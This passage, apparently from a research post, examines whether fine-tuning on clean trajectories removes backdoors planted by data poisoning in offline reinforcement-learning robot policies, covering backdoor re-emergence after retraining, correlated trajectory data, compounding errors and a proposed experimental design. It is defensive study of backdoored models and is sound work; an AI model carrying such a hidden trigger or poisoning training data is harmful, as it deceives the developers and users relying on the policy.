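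A quick return doesn't mean the repaired model is dangerous as it stands, since somebody has to retrain it on poisoned data first. But Min and colleagues also found specially altered inputs that raised ASR by an average of 66 points without any retraining. For a policy, the retraining test would be most relevant to developers who keep adding new recordings, some of which may come from the source of the original poison. They would need to compare the repaired policy with one that never had a backdoor, because any policy can eventually learn one.

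### Why trajectories are different from images

As Wang and colleagues point out, offline reinforcement learning uses correlated trajectories instead of independent samples. If the correlation between two steps shrinks geometrically with the distance between them, $n$ steps contain about as much information for estimating an average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent samples, where $\phi$ is the correlation between neighbouring steps. Ten trajectories of 1,000 steps would then be worth about 530 samples if $\phi$ is 0.9, and about 50 if it is 0.99. A running robot repeats its gait, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why 5,000 images and 5,000 steps are not comparable amounts of data.

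Trajectories from one competent policy also cover a narrow range of situations. They may include thousands of normal strides but hardly any recoveries from a stumble. Fine-tuning could damage the policy's ability to recover without increasing its error on the clean data. This problem was much smaller in the classifier experiments because the images came from the same collection as the test images.

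Small errors can then add up over an episode. A classifier that makes one extra mistake per 1,000 images loses 0.1 points of accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning instead gives a hopping robot an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of falling at each step, and a fall ends the episode. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of lost steps is

$$T - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^T}{\varepsilon} \approx \tfrac12\,\varepsilon T^2 \quad\text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

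With $T = 1{,}000$, a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure at each step shortens the episode by about 5% on average, and a 1 in 1,000 chance shortens it by about 37%. The loss would be smaller for a robot that can stumble and carry on.

Overfitting makes such errors more likely. Even for classifiers, Min and colleagues increased the clean set from 2% to 5% of the training data on harder datasets, because a smaller set hurt accuracy. A developer can hold back some trajectories to check for overfitting, but if there are only ten, holding back two leaves only eight for fine-tuning. Policies may therefore need more clean data than classifiers to preserve their ordinary performance, even if removing the backdoor takes no more.

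### The missing experiment

To answer the question for offline policies, researchers would need to vary the amount of clean data and the learning rate together. One feasible design is:

| Part of the experiment | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Hopper and Half-Cheetah |
| Algorithms | Behaviour cloning, TD3+BC and Decision Transformer |
| Policies | Five backdoored policies and five matched controls for each task and algorithm |
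| Clean data | 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 trajectories, set aside before poisoning |
| Learning rates | Five, from the original rate to 30 times that rate |
| Length of fine-tuning | A tenth of the original number of updates at every setting |
| Measures | Clean return, triggered return and ASR, over 100 episodes each |

This comes to 1,500 fine-tuning runs, which take about as many updates as 150 full training runs. Training the original 60 policies brings the total to about 210, which is practical for models this small. Each control should share its random seed and fine-tuning data with one backdoored policy. The backdoor should target one harmful action, so that both ASR and triggered return are meaningful. The trigger should appear every 20 steps to allow comparison with Gong and colleagues' results.

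Keeping the number of updates fixed would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Another experiment could compare fine-tuning on 10,000 steps of clean data from ten whole trajectories with fine-tuning on 100-step pieces of a hundred different ones. If the pieces removed the backdoor more effectively, the variety of the data would matter as well as the amount.

For each number of trajectories $n$, the main result would be the smallest share of clean return that a developer must give up to recover at least 80% of the loss:

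$$C(n) = \min_{\eta:\ \rho(n,\eta)\,\ge\,0.8}\; \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}(n,\eta)}{R_{\text{before}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of loss recovered and $\eta$ the learning rate. If no learning rate reaches 80%, that amount of data is not enough at any of the rates tested. Researchers should choose the best rate on some of the policies and measure the cost on the others, since picking the best of several noisy runs would make the repair look too cheap.

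Real developers don't know the trigger, so they could not find that best learning rate. The experiments should therefore also test a rule that uses clean return alone, such as choosing the highest learning rate that lowers clean return by no more than 5%. If triggered return recovered under that rule, and stayed high after brief retraining on slightly poisoned data, developers could use clean fine-tuning without knowing the trigger.
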